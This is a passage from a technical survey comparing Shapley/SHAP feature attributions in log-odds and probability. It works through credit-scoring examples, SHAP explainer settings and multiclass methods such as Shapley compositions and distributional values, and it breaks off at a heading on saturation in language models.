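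An input's attribution can be positive for log-odds but negative for probability, or the reverse. Kumar and Chandran found such disagreements for 6% to 11% of applicants at moderate spreads, even in a model that only adds its inputs. *Improving sport horse selection using machine learning* explains the log-odds of a boosted-tree model that predicts which horses will become champion show jumpers. It interprets a positive attribution as a higher predicted probability, because probability always rises with log-odds. That reasoning holds for the model's final output but not for each attribution.

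In tree models, an input's attribution can have opposite signs in log-odds and probability even with a single reference, because the same input can raise the score in one order and lower it in another. Suppose one of two inputs raises the log-odds from 3 to 5 if it comes first, but lowers them from 0.5 to −0.5 if it comes second. Its attribution in log-odds is the average of +2 and −1, which is +0.5. In probability, the rise is only 0.041 and the fall is 0.245, so the attribution is −0.102.

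The choice of reference can matter at least as much as the choice of scale. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov explained each refused borrower's log-odds twice, once against a random sample of applicants who had narrowly passed and once against the narrow passers whom the model treated most similarly to that borrower. The leading reason changed for 32% of the borrowers.

That is more than four times the highest rate in Kumar and Chandran's simulations, where log-odds and probability disagreed about the most important input at most 6.95% of the time. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Sudjianto and Burakov looked only at refusals and used six groups of correlated inputs. But a lender that chose its output scale carefully could still give many applicants a different main reason if it was careless about its comparison group.

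## Averaging before or after the change of scale

Shapley attributions in log-odds depend on whether the analyst averages before or after converting to log-odds. The Shapley value requires an expected output for every set of known inputs, so the analyst has to average over the hidden inputs. Averaging the log-odds gives different attributions from averaging the probabilities and then converting the result to log-odds, even though both sets of attributions are in log-odds.

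In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, a borrower's log-odds of default are either 0 or 4, with equal chance, depending on something the lender doesn't know yet. The average log-odds are 2. The corresponding probabilities are 50% and 98.2%, which average to 74.1%, and a probability of 74.1% has log-odds of only 1.05. The two averages differ because the probability saturates as the log-odds rise. Raising the log-odds from 2 to 4 adds 10 percentage points to the probability, while lowering them from 2 to 0 removes 38.

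### The running example both ways

Averaging the index gives the applicant attributions of 1 for income and 1 for savings. To average probabilities instead, the lender can start from the expected probabilities behind the attributions of 0.282 and 0.195, and convert each one back to standard-deviation units. By Kumar and Chandran's formula, the expected probability is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, so converting it back just removes the $\Phi$:

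$$v(S) = \frac{\mu_S}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_S^2}}$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the mean and variance of the index when the lender knows only the inputs in $S$.

| What the lender knows | Average index | Average probability | Average probability in standard-deviation units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 0.760 | 0.707 |
| Savings only | 1 | 0.673 | 0.447 |
| Both | 2 | 0.977 | 2 |

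The attributions from the last column are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[0.707 + (2 - 0.447)\bigr] \approx 1.13, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[0.447 + (2 - 0.707)\bigr] \approx 0.87$$

"In probability" is ambiguous in the same way. A lender could average the index and then convert each average to a probability, which gives 0.5, 0.841, 0.841 and 0.977. Income and savings would then get 0.239 each. There are therefore four sets of attributions for this applicant, with income listed first:

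| | Reported in standard-deviation units | Reported in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average the index | 1 and 1 | 0.239 and 0.239 |
| Average the probability | 1.13 and 0.87 | 0.282 and 0.195 |

Income's share depends more here on what the lender averages than on the unit. It is 50% in both cells of the top row, and 57% and 59% in the bottom row.

When a model has only two inputs, the unit can't change which one is more important. The first attribution minus the second is $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$, and their sum is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)$. The signs of these two quantities determine which attribution is further from zero, and applying a strictly increasing function to every $v(S)$ leaves both signs unchanged.

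When Kumar and Chandran compared log-odds with probability, they changed both the unit and the quantity they averaged. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the most important input differed between the two scales for 3.53% of applicants. All of these differences must come from the averaging.

The unit can still change the sign of an attribution. Suppose we average the probabilities for an applicant with an income of −0.5 and savings of 2. If the lender learns the income first, the expected probability falls from 50% to 36%. If the lender already knows the savings, learning the income removes doubt and raises the probability from 81% to 93%. The fall is larger than the rise in probability, so income's attribution is −0.010, but the rise is larger in standard-deviation units, where the attribution is +0.126. With three or more inputs, changing the unit can also change their ranking.

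### Rare inputs with large effects

One of the earlier objections to log-odds is an objection to averaging them. In the example from SHAP's documentation, input A has a common bonus of 1 and input B a rare bonus of 100. B received 92% of the total attribution when the score was explained, but A received 81% when the probability was explained. The documentation attributes the change to the squashing effect of the logistic curve. If one averages the probabilities and then converts them to log-odds, the attributions are −0.47 for A and −0.11 for B, so A's share is again 81%, even though the unit is log-odds.

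The same is true of the rare bankruptcy. When 5% of applicants had one and the lender averaged log-odds, doubling its coefficient from −8 to −16 doubled the attribution for applicants without one from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose instead that the lender averages probabilities and knows everything about an applicant except whether there is a past bankruptcy, and that the applicant's log-odds of repayment are 2 without one. The expected probability of repayment is 83.7%, or 1.635 in log-odds, so learning that there was no bankruptcy adds 0.365. Doubling the coefficient raises this to 0.366.

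### Shrinking coefficients

The factor $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ also appears in a well-known problem with logit and probit models. Leaving a relevant input out of one of these models shrinks the coefficients of the remaining inputs towards zero, even if those inputs are independent of the missing one. In ordinary linear regression, leaving out an independent input does not systematically change the other coefficients.

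In the running example, the coefficient of income fell from 1 to 0.707 when savings became part of luck. In a model with savings but no income, the coefficient of savings would be $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447. The applicant's inputs are both 1, so 0.707 and 0.447 are also the two middle values in the last column of the table above.

Averaging probabilities therefore gives the same result here as fitting four separate models, one for each set of inputs, and comparing their predictions. Averaging the index uses the full model's coefficients for every set. In a logit model, hiding an input that contributes a variance of $\sigma^2$ to the log-odds multiplies the other coefficients by about $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/2.55}$, by Kumar and Chandran's approximation. A variance of 2.55 therefore cuts them by about 29%.

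Shrinkage also explains why income now gets more credit than savings. If the lender learns the savings first, they count for only 0.447 because income is still hidden. Learning the income then adds 1 for income and raises the savings' contribution from 0.447 to 1, a total gain of 1.553. In the other order, learning the savings adds 1 for savings and raises income's contribution from 0.707 to 1, a total gain of 1.293. Each input gets some credit for making the other count fully, and income gets more because hiding it causes more shrinkage.

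A missing input can change the attributions of the other inputs with either order of averaging. If the lender loses its data on savings, income's attribution falls to 0.707, from 1 with index averaging or from 1.13 with probability averaging. With probability averaging, the drop is again income's half of its interaction with savings.

### When attributions measure evidence

Averaging probabilities has a statistical justification, which Sudjianto and Burakov state as Proposition 2 of their paper. It has three conditions. The model's probabilities must be correct, the analyst must draw hidden values from their distribution given the known ones, and the averaging must be in probability. The average then equals the actual rate of the outcome among people with the known values:

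$$\mathbb{E}[p(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = P(Y = 1 \mid x_S)$$

Here $p(X)$ is the model's probability, and $Y = 1$ means that the outcome occurs. If half of a group has a 50% chance of default and the other half has a 98.2% chance, 74.1% of the group will default. That rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Averaging the log-odds of the two halves instead gives 2, which corresponds to a default rate of 88%, too high for the group.

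Let $v(S)$ be the log-odds of this rate. By Bayes' rule, $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$ is the weight of evidence that the inputs in $S$ provide about the outcome, so the Shapley values divide the evidence in the whole record among its inputs. The three conditions are sufficient for this result but, as Sudjianto and Burakov note, they don't rule out agreement in other cases.

SHAP's documentation describes log-odds as the scale of evidence. A correct model's predicted log-odds do measure evidence, but the average of several log-odds generally doesn't equal the evidence provided by the known inputs.

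If the probit in the running example is correct, the odds of repayment are 1 to 1 when the lender knows nothing, 3.2 to 1 given income, 2.1 to 1 given savings and 43 to 1 given both. The weights of evidence are the logarithms of these odds: 0, 1.15, 0.72 and 3.76. The Shapley values in log-odds are 2.10 for income and 1.66 for savings. They come from the same expected probabilities as the values of 1.13 and 0.87 in standard-deviation units.

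### Conditional weight of evidence

A credit analyst may be more interested in what one fact adds to everything else in the file. Sudjianto and Burakov call this the conditional weight of evidence:

$$W_j(x) = \operatorname{logit} P(Y = 1 \mid x) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y = 1 \mid x_{-j})$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the log-odds of $p$, and $x_{-j}$ is the record without input $j$. This is the evidence from an input that the lender learns last. Income has a conditional weight of 3.04 in the running example, because it raises the odds from 2.1 to 43. Savings have 2.61.

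These two weights sum to 5.65, above the total evidence of 3.76. The sum can also be too low. If a file contains two copies of the same missed payment, removing either one loses no information, so both have a conditional weight of zero. Averaging over every order, as the Shapley value does, makes the weights sum to the total evidence and splits the payment's evidence equally between the two copies.

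Sudjianto and Burakov tested these measures on simulated credit files, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. They divided each file into six groups of related inputs, such as missed payments and use of available credit. For the refused applicants, the average total evidence of default ranged from 1.39 to 1.58 across five runs, but the average sum of the conditional weights was only 0.74 to 0.88. Much of the evidence in these files appeared in more than one group.

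The overlap can greatly reduce the evidence that an input adds. Using less than 20% of the available credit had a traditional weight of evidence of −1.71, strongly in the applicant's favour. Given the rest of the file, the evidence from this group of inputs averaged only −0.49 for applicants with long credit histories and −0.12 for those with short ones. Low credit use is a sign of financial health, but the payment record and recent credit applications already contain much of the same information.

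The average conditional weight among defaulters is never lower than the average among non-defaulters, and the two are equal only if the input adds no information about default beyond the rest of the file. Sudjianto and Burakov call the difference between these averages the conditional information value.

The naive Bayes classifier is unusual in that averaging probabilities keeps the attributions additive. Lemaire and colleagues attribute the difference between its weights of evidence and its Shapley values in log-odds to whether the averaging comes before or after the conversion to log-odds. In the earlier example, having a savings account had a weight of 0.69 and a Shapley value of 0.54. The gap of 0.16 is the difference between the average log-odds and the log-odds of the average probability.

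If a naive Bayes model is correct and unweighted, each known input multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever else the lender knows. Averaging probabilities over the conditional distribution and then converting to log-odds therefore gives each input its ordinary weight of evidence. Averaging log-odds instead shifts each input's attribution by an amount that Lemaire and Clérot proved is the same for every person. These shifts add up to the gap between the two baselines.

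### What the software computes

The SHAP package can average either log-odds or probabilities, depending on the explainer and its settings. The following table uses the logit version of the running example, with coefficients of about 1.6. The TreeExplainer rows assume a boosted-tree model that reproduces the logit exactly.

| Explainer and setting | What it averages | Unit of the result | Income and savings |
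|---|---|---|---|
| TreeExplainer, raw | Log-odds | Log-odds | 1.60 and 1.60 |
| TreeExplainer, probability | Probability | Probability | 0.27 and 0.19 |
| LinearExplainer | Log-odds | Log-odds | 1.60 and 1.60 |
| KernelExplainer on probabilities, default link | Probability | Probability | 0.27 and 0.19 |
| KernelExplainer on probabilities, logit link | Probability | Log-odds | 1.80 and 1.39 |

By default, TreeExplainer explains the trees' raw output, so it averages log-odds for boosted trees but probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. In probability mode, SHAP converts the output for each case to a probability before averaging. This mode works only with interventional averaging, which ignores the correlations between hidden and known inputs. SHAP automatically checks that the attributions add up to the output, but currently only for the raw output.

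None of TreeExplainer's documented output modes gives the log-odds of an average probability. For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP's LinearExplainer uses the exact formula for the index.

KernelExplainer calls the model without using its internal structure. It replaces hidden inputs with values from a sample of other cases and averages the model's outputs. The default link function leaves these averages unchanged. With the logit link, according to SHAP's documentation, the explainer averages probabilities and reports attributions in log-odds.

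An analyst can therefore get log-odds attributions from KernelExplainer in two ways, and a chart of either result could carry the same label. With a function that returns log-odds and the default link, the attributions are 1.60 and 1.60. With a function that returns probabilities and the logit link, they are 1.80 and 1.39.

In Seldon's wine tutorial, two inputs swapped places between KernelSHAP and the exact formula. The tutorial used the logit link for KernelSHAP, so the two methods averaged different quantities. This difference may partly explain the swap, although KernelSHAP's estimates also vary with the cases it samples.

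The package's general interface, Explainer, has another option, linearize_link, which is meant to keep models such as logistic regression additive. According to SHAP's documentation, averaging through a nonlinear link would give even a logistic regression interaction effects. In the running example, the lender's averaging of probabilities produced such an interaction, equal to $2 - 0.707 - 0.447$, or about 0.85 standard deviations.

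SHAP turns linearize_link on by default, but the option matters only if the analyst replaces the default link. An analyst who chooses the logit link and leaves the option on gets additive attributions for a logistic regression. The explainer therefore can't be using the log-odds of the average probability for every set of inputs, because those values would produce interactions. KernelExplainer doesn't list linearize_link among its parameters, so choosing the logit link there can have a different effect.

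The scale of the averages also depends on what the analyst passes to SHAP's Explainer. In an earlier version of the source code, Explainer checks whether LinearExplainer fits the model, then TreeExplainer, and uses a more general method if neither does. In that version, passing a fitted logistic regression gives averages of log-odds, while passing the function that calculates its probabilities gives averages of probabilities unless the analyst changes the link.

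Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 cause a further problem because their log-odds are infinite. The GitHub issue *KernelShap returns no explanations when link='logit'* reports that one such prediction in a batch causes an error that leaves every case in the batch unexplained. Averaging log-odds would be even more fragile, because a single sampled case with a probability of 0 would make the average infinite, while the average probability would usually stay between 0 and 1.

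The probability option in Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module* takes a shortcut by approximately rescaling attributions from log-odds to probabilities. If the rescaling is proportional, income and savings in the running example would get 0.239 each, because they would keep their shares from the index. These attributions would be in probability units but would not reflect the uncertainty that gave income more credit.

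Proportional rescaling can also give attributions the wrong sign. With an intercept of 1, an applicant with an income 0.2 below average and average savings had a total of −0.2 on the index but +0.130 in probability. Scaling the first total to match the second would multiply every attribution by a negative number and turn the −0.2 for income into +0.130.

### Choosing what to average

Averaging the index is better for explaining how a logit or probit model calculates its score, because it keeps the attributions additive. The attributions also describe the score correctly when the model predicts badly, but interpreting them as evidence requires the probabilities to be right.

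Averaging probabilities can also mislead applicants, and converting back to standard-deviation units doesn't help. In the earlier example, an income 0.2 below average had a positive attribution in probability. After the conversion, its attribution is still positive, at +0.26 standard deviations, whereas it is −0.2 when the lender averages the index.

Averaging probabilities is better for explaining what the inputs reveal about the outcome. Each intermediate value then corresponds to a repayment rate that the lender can check, which isn't true of the average index.

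The main difficulty is estimating the conditional probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov's preferred method trains a second model to predict the full model's probability from only some of the inputs. Its errors for conditional weights were 0.09 to 0.18 in log-odds, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for a method that trained the second model on actual defaults. The full model's probabilities are less noisy than yes-or-no outcomes, and some of the two models' errors cancel.

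Dividing the evidence over all orders takes more work because it needs one of these extra models for every set of input groups except the empty and full ones. Six groups required 62 models, and the number roughly doubles with each added group. In the simulation, the results were fairly accurate, with errors of 0.05 to 0.18 for quantities whose standard deviations ranged from 0.28 to 1.14, but that accuracy depended on a good full model.

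Lenders have an additional problem because they usually see repayment only for the applicants they accepted. In the simulation, a past lending policy accepted 69% of applicants. The default rate was 3.3% among those accepted, compared with 8.7% among all applicants. If the policy turned away people who used most of their credit, credit use would be unusually low among the accepted applicants. Averaging over them would then give the wrong evidence for new applicants, even if the model was correct for every complete record.

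Correlated inputs make it important to average over the right distribution as well as on the right scale. With a correlation of 0.5 between income and savings, the applicant's attributions in standard-deviation units are:

| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Average the index, ignoring the correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Average the index, using the correlation | 0.625 | 1.375 |
| Average the probability, ignoring the correlation | 1.13 | 0.87 |
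| Average the probability, using the correlation | 0.97 | 1.03 |

If the model is correct, only the last row uses the true repayment rates at every step, and it gives savings a slightly larger attribution than income. KernelExplainer with the logit link ignores the correlation, so it would give income the larger attribution. Its attributions would neither add up the way the model does nor measure the evidence in the inputs, so this combination is hard to justify when the inputs are strongly correlated.

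Sudjianto and Burakov average probabilities to measure evidence about default, but they use differences in log-odds to explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with people who passed. The lender's score caused the refusal, so an accurate account of the score is more relevant to that explanation, even if the score gives too much weight to some evidence.

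## Several classes and whole distributions as the output

Suppose a lender's model predicts three outcomes: repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting. With two classes, the probability of one determines the other, but with three, no single probability describes the whole prediction. An input can make late payment more likely and either default or payment on time less likely, and the lender would welcome only a shift away from default.

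Analysts usually calculate a separate set of attributions for each class. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes the result as a three-dimensional table with one number for every combination of case, input and class. Analysts still have to choose an output scale, and the most obvious one, the raw score, has a new problem when there are several classes.

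### Raw scores are not unique

A logit model for several classes gives each class $k$ its own weighted sum of the inputs, $F_k$. The softmax function converts these raw scores to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{F_k}}{\sum_j e^{F_j}}$$

Let the scores be $2x_1 + x_2$ for paying on time, $x_1$ for paying late and 0 for defaulting. As before, $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings. Both average zero, and the applicant has 1 for each. The applicant's scores are 3, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Someone with average income and savings has a one-in-three chance of each outcome.

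Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, so the probabilities stay the same. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, state this as a general property of models that add up their inputs within each class. The attributions do change, however. Subtracting $2x_1 + x_2$ from every score has this effect:

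| Class | Income, original scores | Income, shifted scores | Savings, original scores | Savings, shifted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Late | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Default | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Two analysts could easily end up with these two versions, because many programs fix the score of one class, the base class, at zero. The original scores use "default" as the base class, and the shifted ones use "payment on time".

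The differences between classes are the same in both versions, because the function $g$ appears in every class's score and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In both, income adds 1 to the score for paying on time relative to paying late, and 2 relative to defaulting. A score difference is the log-odds of one class against another, $F_j - F_k = \ln(p_j/p_k)$, so it depends on the model's predicted probabilities and not on the arbitrary choice of $g$.

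Raw scores can mislead even when everyone uses the same version of them. In the original scores, income has an attribution of +1 for late payment. But learning the applicant's income lowers the chance of late payment from 33% to 24%, because the score for paying on time rises by even more. Zhang and colleagues drew the score curves of six models that have three classes and one input and make identical predictions. The curves all rise in one model, all fall in another, and oscillate in a third.

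The problem remains even with a natural base class. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on nearly four million US births from 2011, with survival as the base class and eleven categories of death. All eleven curves fell as birthweight rose to 3 kg, which suggested that low birthweight raises every risk. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the causes didn't differ more. In fact, the model gave the smallest babies a lower probability of dying in an accident, but their probability of survival was lower by a larger factor, so their accident risk relative to survival was still higher.

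They choose the function $g$ so that each class's curve rises and falls with that class's average log-probability. This makes the curves safer to read one at a time, although it is still a choice among equivalent sets of scores.

### One class against the rest or against another

An analyst can avoid the problem by explaining quantities that depend only on the probabilities. One option is to compare each class with all the others together, and another is to compare two classes directly. For the applicant's chance of paying late, the comparisons give very different attributions in log-odds. The reference here is a person with average income and savings:

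| Comparison | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Late against default | +1 | 0 |
| Late against on time | −1 | −1 |
| Late against the rest | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The first two rows are differences between scores, so they keep the additive form of the model. The third doesn't, because the log-odds of one class against the rest are

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = F_k - \ln\sum_{j\neq k} e^{F_j}$$

and the last term is not a weighted sum of the inputs. Income lowers these log-odds by 0.43 if the lender learns it first and by 0.74 if second. Once the lender knows that the savings are good, "the rest" consists mostly of people who pay on time, and income helps them more than it helps late payers.

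Naive Bayes has a similar difficulty, because merging several classes usually makes its inputs dependent. Lemaire and Clérot need an extra independence assumption to write the log-odds of one class against the rest as a sum with one term per input.

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explain each class separately for language models that classify financial text. They note that, by linearity, the attribution for the difference between two class probabilities is the difference between their attributions.

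*An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability* (Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov, 2021) applies SHAP to a random forest that sorts seeds into three classes. The first three columns of numbers are the paper's attributions for one seed, which the model places in class 2. The last two are differences calculated from those attributions.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 2 against 1 | Class 2 against 3 |
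|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groove length | −0.205 | 0.254 | −0.049 | 0.459 | 0.303 |
| Kernel length | −0.080 | 0.128 | −0.048 | 0.208 | 0.176 |
| Perimeter | −0.036 | 0.109 | −0.073 | 0.145 | 0.182 |
| Area | −0.019 | 0.108 | −0.088 | 0.127 | 0.196 |

The three class attributions in each row add up to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Groove length matters most in both comparisons, followed by kernel length in the comparison with class 1 and area in the comparison with class 3. Someone asking why the model chose one class usually has a particular alternative in mind, and comparing the chosen class with all the others together doesn't explain why the model preferred it to that alternative.

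The number of pairs grows from 3 with three classes to 45 with ten. A common shortcut is to add up the absolute values of an input's attributions over all classes, as Lemaire and colleagues suggested for naive Bayes. Lemaire and Clérot now advise against this for comparing individuals, because the total doesn't show which classes an input favours. An input that moves ten percentage points of probability from default to late payment gets the same total as one that moves ten points from late payment to default.

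### Shapley compositions

Another objection Noé and colleagues raise to explaining each class separately is that the explanations may not fit together. In the lending example, each class starts with log-odds of −0.69 against the rest. Adding income's attributions and converting back gives probabilities of 66.5%, 21.8% and 8.2%. These add up to only 96.6%, so they don't describe any possible prediction.

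Their alternative gives each input one attribution that covers all the classes. They treat the probabilities as a composition, a set of proportions in which only the ratios matter. The statistician John Aitchison defined arithmetic for compositions. Adding two compositions means multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to 1, so the composition with equal proportions acts as zero. Multiplying a composition by a number means raising each proportion to that power and rescaling.

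A Shapley composition is the ordinary Shapley formula with these operations in place of addition and multiplication. In the lending example, the attributions are:

| | On time | Late | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Income | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Savings | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Prediction | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

Multiplying the first three rows together and rescaling gives the fourth. Savings have equal proportions for late payment and default, so they leave the ratio between those outcomes unchanged. Adding the same function to every raw score would not change the table, because it would multiply all three proportions by the same factor, which rescaling removes.

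Noé and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule has the same form, since it multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods and rescales the results to give the updated probabilities. Shapley compositions therefore resemble weights of evidence for several hypotheses at once. The resemblance is imperfect because the method averages log-ratios over the hidden inputs, much like averaging log-odds in a two-class model. As a result, the intermediate distributions may not match actual outcome rates.

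A change of coordinates turns this arithmetic into ordinary vector addition. For three classes, Noé and colleagues use

$$\tilde p_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}, \qquad \tilde p_2 = \sqrt{\frac23}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}{p_3}$$

With the outcomes in the order of the table, the first coordinate compares the probability of paying on time with that of paying late. The second compares the geometric mean of those two probabilities with the probability of default. The attribution for income is the arrow (0.71, 1.22), and the attribution for savings is (0.71, 0.41). Placed end to end, the arrows lead from the baseline at (0, 0) to the prediction at (1.41, 1.63). The length of each arrow, 1.41 for income and 0.82 for savings, measures how strongly that input changes the distribution, and its direction shows which classes the input favours.

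Noé and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem like Shapley's. They break any value function into simple games, each worth one unit along one coordinate once a certain group of inputs is complete. Symmetry and efficiency require that unit to be split equally within the group, and linearity extends the result to every other game.

The theorem lists only linearity, symmetry and efficiency, which are not enough. Splitting the total equally among all the inputs would satisfy all three, even if some inputs did nothing. The proof gives zero to inputs outside the group, which also requires the dummy condition. The result holds with that condition added, but it still assumes Aitchison's arithmetic. Ordinary Shapley values for each class probability satisfy the same conditions under ordinary addition.

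One of the paper's examples explains why a classifier identified an iris as the species *versicolor*. The lengths of the attributions were 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The attributions for the two petal measurements pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99). The attribution for petal length had almost no component in the direction of another species, *virginica*, so the paper concludes that petal length did not contribute to the probability of *virginica*.

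A feature can have a zero component in the direction of a class and still change that class's probability. In the lending example, income has exactly zero component in the direction of late payment, because 0.245 is the geometric mean of 0.665 and 0.090. Yet learning the income of a person with otherwise average inputs lowers the probability of late payment from 33% to 24%. A zero component means only that the ratio of the class's probability to the geometric mean of the other classes' probabilities stays the same.

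Compositions also share a weakness of log-odds, because they depend on ratios even when the probabilities are tiny. An input that cut the risk of default from 0.1% to 0.001%, without changing the ratio of the other two outcomes, would get an arrow of length 3.8. That is more than twice the length of income's arrow, although the risk fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The arrows are hard to draw for more than four classes. Noé and colleagues explain a model that recognises handwritten digits, whose ten classes need nine coordinates, so they plot two coordinates at a time. One of their plots compares 0 with 6 on one axis, and 1 with the pair 7 and 8 on the other. They also show each composition as a bar chart, which covers every class but makes the addition harder to see.

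### Distributional values

*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* treats the classes themselves as the output, since it argues against explaining only their probabilities. Each input gets a random variable instead of a single number. This variable records changes of class, such as from default to late payment.

The construction extends the probit model's idea of luck by giving each class its own luck term. The outcome is the class with the highest sum of score and luck. If the luck terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, whose curve is a lopsided bell, the chance of each class is exactly its softmax probability.

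Let $Y(S,\varepsilon)$ be the resulting class when the model has only the inputs in $S$ and the luck terms are $\varepsilon$. The paper replaces missing inputs with reference values. It writes class $k$ as a vector $e_k$, with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The distributional value of input $i$ is

$$\xi_i = Y(S\cup\{i\},\varepsilon) - Y(S,\varepsilon)$$

where $S$ is a random set drawn with the usual Shapley probabilities. A value of $e_r - e_s$ means that adding the input flipped the class from $s$ to $r$, and a value of zero means that the class stayed the same. The probability of a particular flip is

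$$P(\xi_i = e_r - e_s) = \sum_S w(S)\,P\bigl(Y(S\cup\{i\},\varepsilon)=e_r,\;Y(S,\varepsilon)=e_s\bigr)$$

with $w(S)$ the Shapley weight of the set. The luck is the same before and after the input is added. Without this rule, an input that did nothing would still appear to change the class whenever two separate draws happened to differ.

The paper derives an exact formula for these probabilities in a softmax model. For the applicant, again compared with a person of average income and savings, it gives:

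| Flip | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Default to on time | 0.186 | 0.085 |
| Late to on time | 0.113 | 0.126 |
| Default to late | 0.020 | 0 |
| Any change | 0.320 | 0.211 |

Income is more likely than savings to change the outcome, but savings are slightly more likely to turn a late payer into a punctual one. The ordinary attributions in probability are the averages of these flips. For late payment, income's attribution is 0.020 − 0.113 = −0.093. This single number does not show that income moves some people into the late-payment class as well as out of it.

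Averaging can also hide an input's effect completely. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present, and 0 otherwise. Each input changes the output from 0 to 1 when it comes first and from 1 to 0 when it comes second, so both Shapley values are zero. The distributional value shows that each input always changes the output.

The paper ranked the inputs of a logistic model that sorted irises into three species, first by their probability of causing any change and then by their summed absolute Shapley values. The two rankings differed for about 80% of the flowers in the training data, and about a third of those differences involved the most important input.

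A larger case study tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for gender stereotypes. The prompts were sentences such as "She works as a", several rephrasings, and versions with a male subject. The input of interest was the subject's gender, and the classes were about 100 possible continuations. Changing the subject from male to female changed the continuation with probability 0.801 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.458 in the larger one. The most likely change was from "pilot" to "nurse" in the small version (0.295) and from "lawyer" to "nurse" in the larger one (0.072). For sentences about where someone wanted to go with friends, the total probability of a change was only 0.280 in the small version and 0.126 in the larger one.

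These results show where the probability moved, which separate attributions for "nurse" and "pilot" would not. However, with three or more classes, the flips depend partly on how one models the randomness. The paper incorrectly states that every exact representation of the randomness gives the same distributional values.

Consider the step where the lender learns the income first, and the probabilities change from one third each to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With Gumbel luck, 21% of cases flip from default to on time, 12% from late to on time and 3% from default to late. One could instead draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and divide that range among the outcomes in order. The probabilities before and after would be identical, but now 33% of cases would flip from late to on time, 24% from default to late and none from default to on time. The Gumbel version has the advantage of not depending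 on the order of the classes. Still, the model supplies only the probabilities, and a statement that gender turned 29.5% of "pilots" into "nurses" would go beyond them. (The figure is also a share of all continuations, not of the pilots.)

The distributional value describes a class drawn at random from the predicted distribution, so it also does not match classifiers that always report the most likely class. If the lender already knows the applicant's savings, paying on time is the most likely outcome both before and after it learns the income, yet the distributional value shows a flip in 28% of cases. Describing a random draw suits a language model that samples its next word, but a lender that acts on the most likely class would need attributions for that decision.

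Distributional values keep all the information in the ordinary probability attributions, and an input that changes nothing still gets zero. For any fixed random draw, the inputs' changes, averaged over all orders, add up to the full change of class. The explanation is much longer, though, because each input has 7 possible values with three classes and 91 with ten.

### Distances between distributions

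Utkin and colleagues instead reduce each distribution to one number. Let $P_S$ be the predicted distribution when only the inputs in $S$ are known, and $P_N$ the full prediction. They measure how much closer each input brings the partial prediction to the full one:

$$\phi_i = \sum_S w(S)\,\bigl[D(P_S,P_N) - D(P_{S\cup\{i\}},P_N)\bigr]$$

$D$ can be any of several measures of the difference between distributions. The attributions add up to $D(P_\varnothing,P_N)$, the distance from the starting prediction to the final one, so efficiency still holds. To explain the predicted class instead, Utkin and colleagues replace $P_N$ with a distribution that gives that class probability 1.

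Most of the calculations use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two sets of cumulative probabilities. This requires putting the classes in order, and some classes, such as species of iris, have no natural order. With the lender's outcomes in their natural order of on time, late and default, income gets 0.300 and savings get 0.211. If late payment comes first, followed by on time and default, the attributions fall to 0.165 and 0.126 for the same model and applicant.

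Utkin and colleagues chose the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance mainly to account for limited training data. They let each predicted distribution vary within a range and calculate an interval for each attribution. The distance keeps these intervals fairly easy to compute. In one example, with data on the bacterium *E. coli*, the interval for the input with the largest attribution lay entirely inside the runner-up's, so the ranking was uncertain.

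Noé and colleagues object that a distance measures the strength of an input's effect but not its direction. The sign of an attribution shows whether the input moved the partial prediction towards or away from the full one, but not which classes gained or lost. Suppose the full prediction is 80% on-time payment, 10% late payment and 10% default. At one step, an input changes the partial prediction from 10%, 80% and 10% to 10%, 10% and 80%. It has moved 70 percentage points from late payment to default, but both partial predictions are equally far from the full one, so this step adds nothing to the input's attribution.

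Utkin and colleagues accept this result because the input has brought the lender no closer to the final prediction. That is reasonable if the lender only wants to rank inputs by how much they helped it reach the prediction. But the result leaves out important information if the lender wants to know what the input indicates about the applicant, since a late payment and a default cost very different amounts.

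## Experiments that compare log-odds and probability

The formulas show how attributions in log-odds and probability differ, but finding out which are more useful takes experiments. Delaunay made the most direct comparison in November 2026 by explaining the same answers from several language models in both units. Dervovic and colleagues tested what people can do with numbers in each unit, but used coefficients rather than Shapley attributions.

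### Saturation in language models

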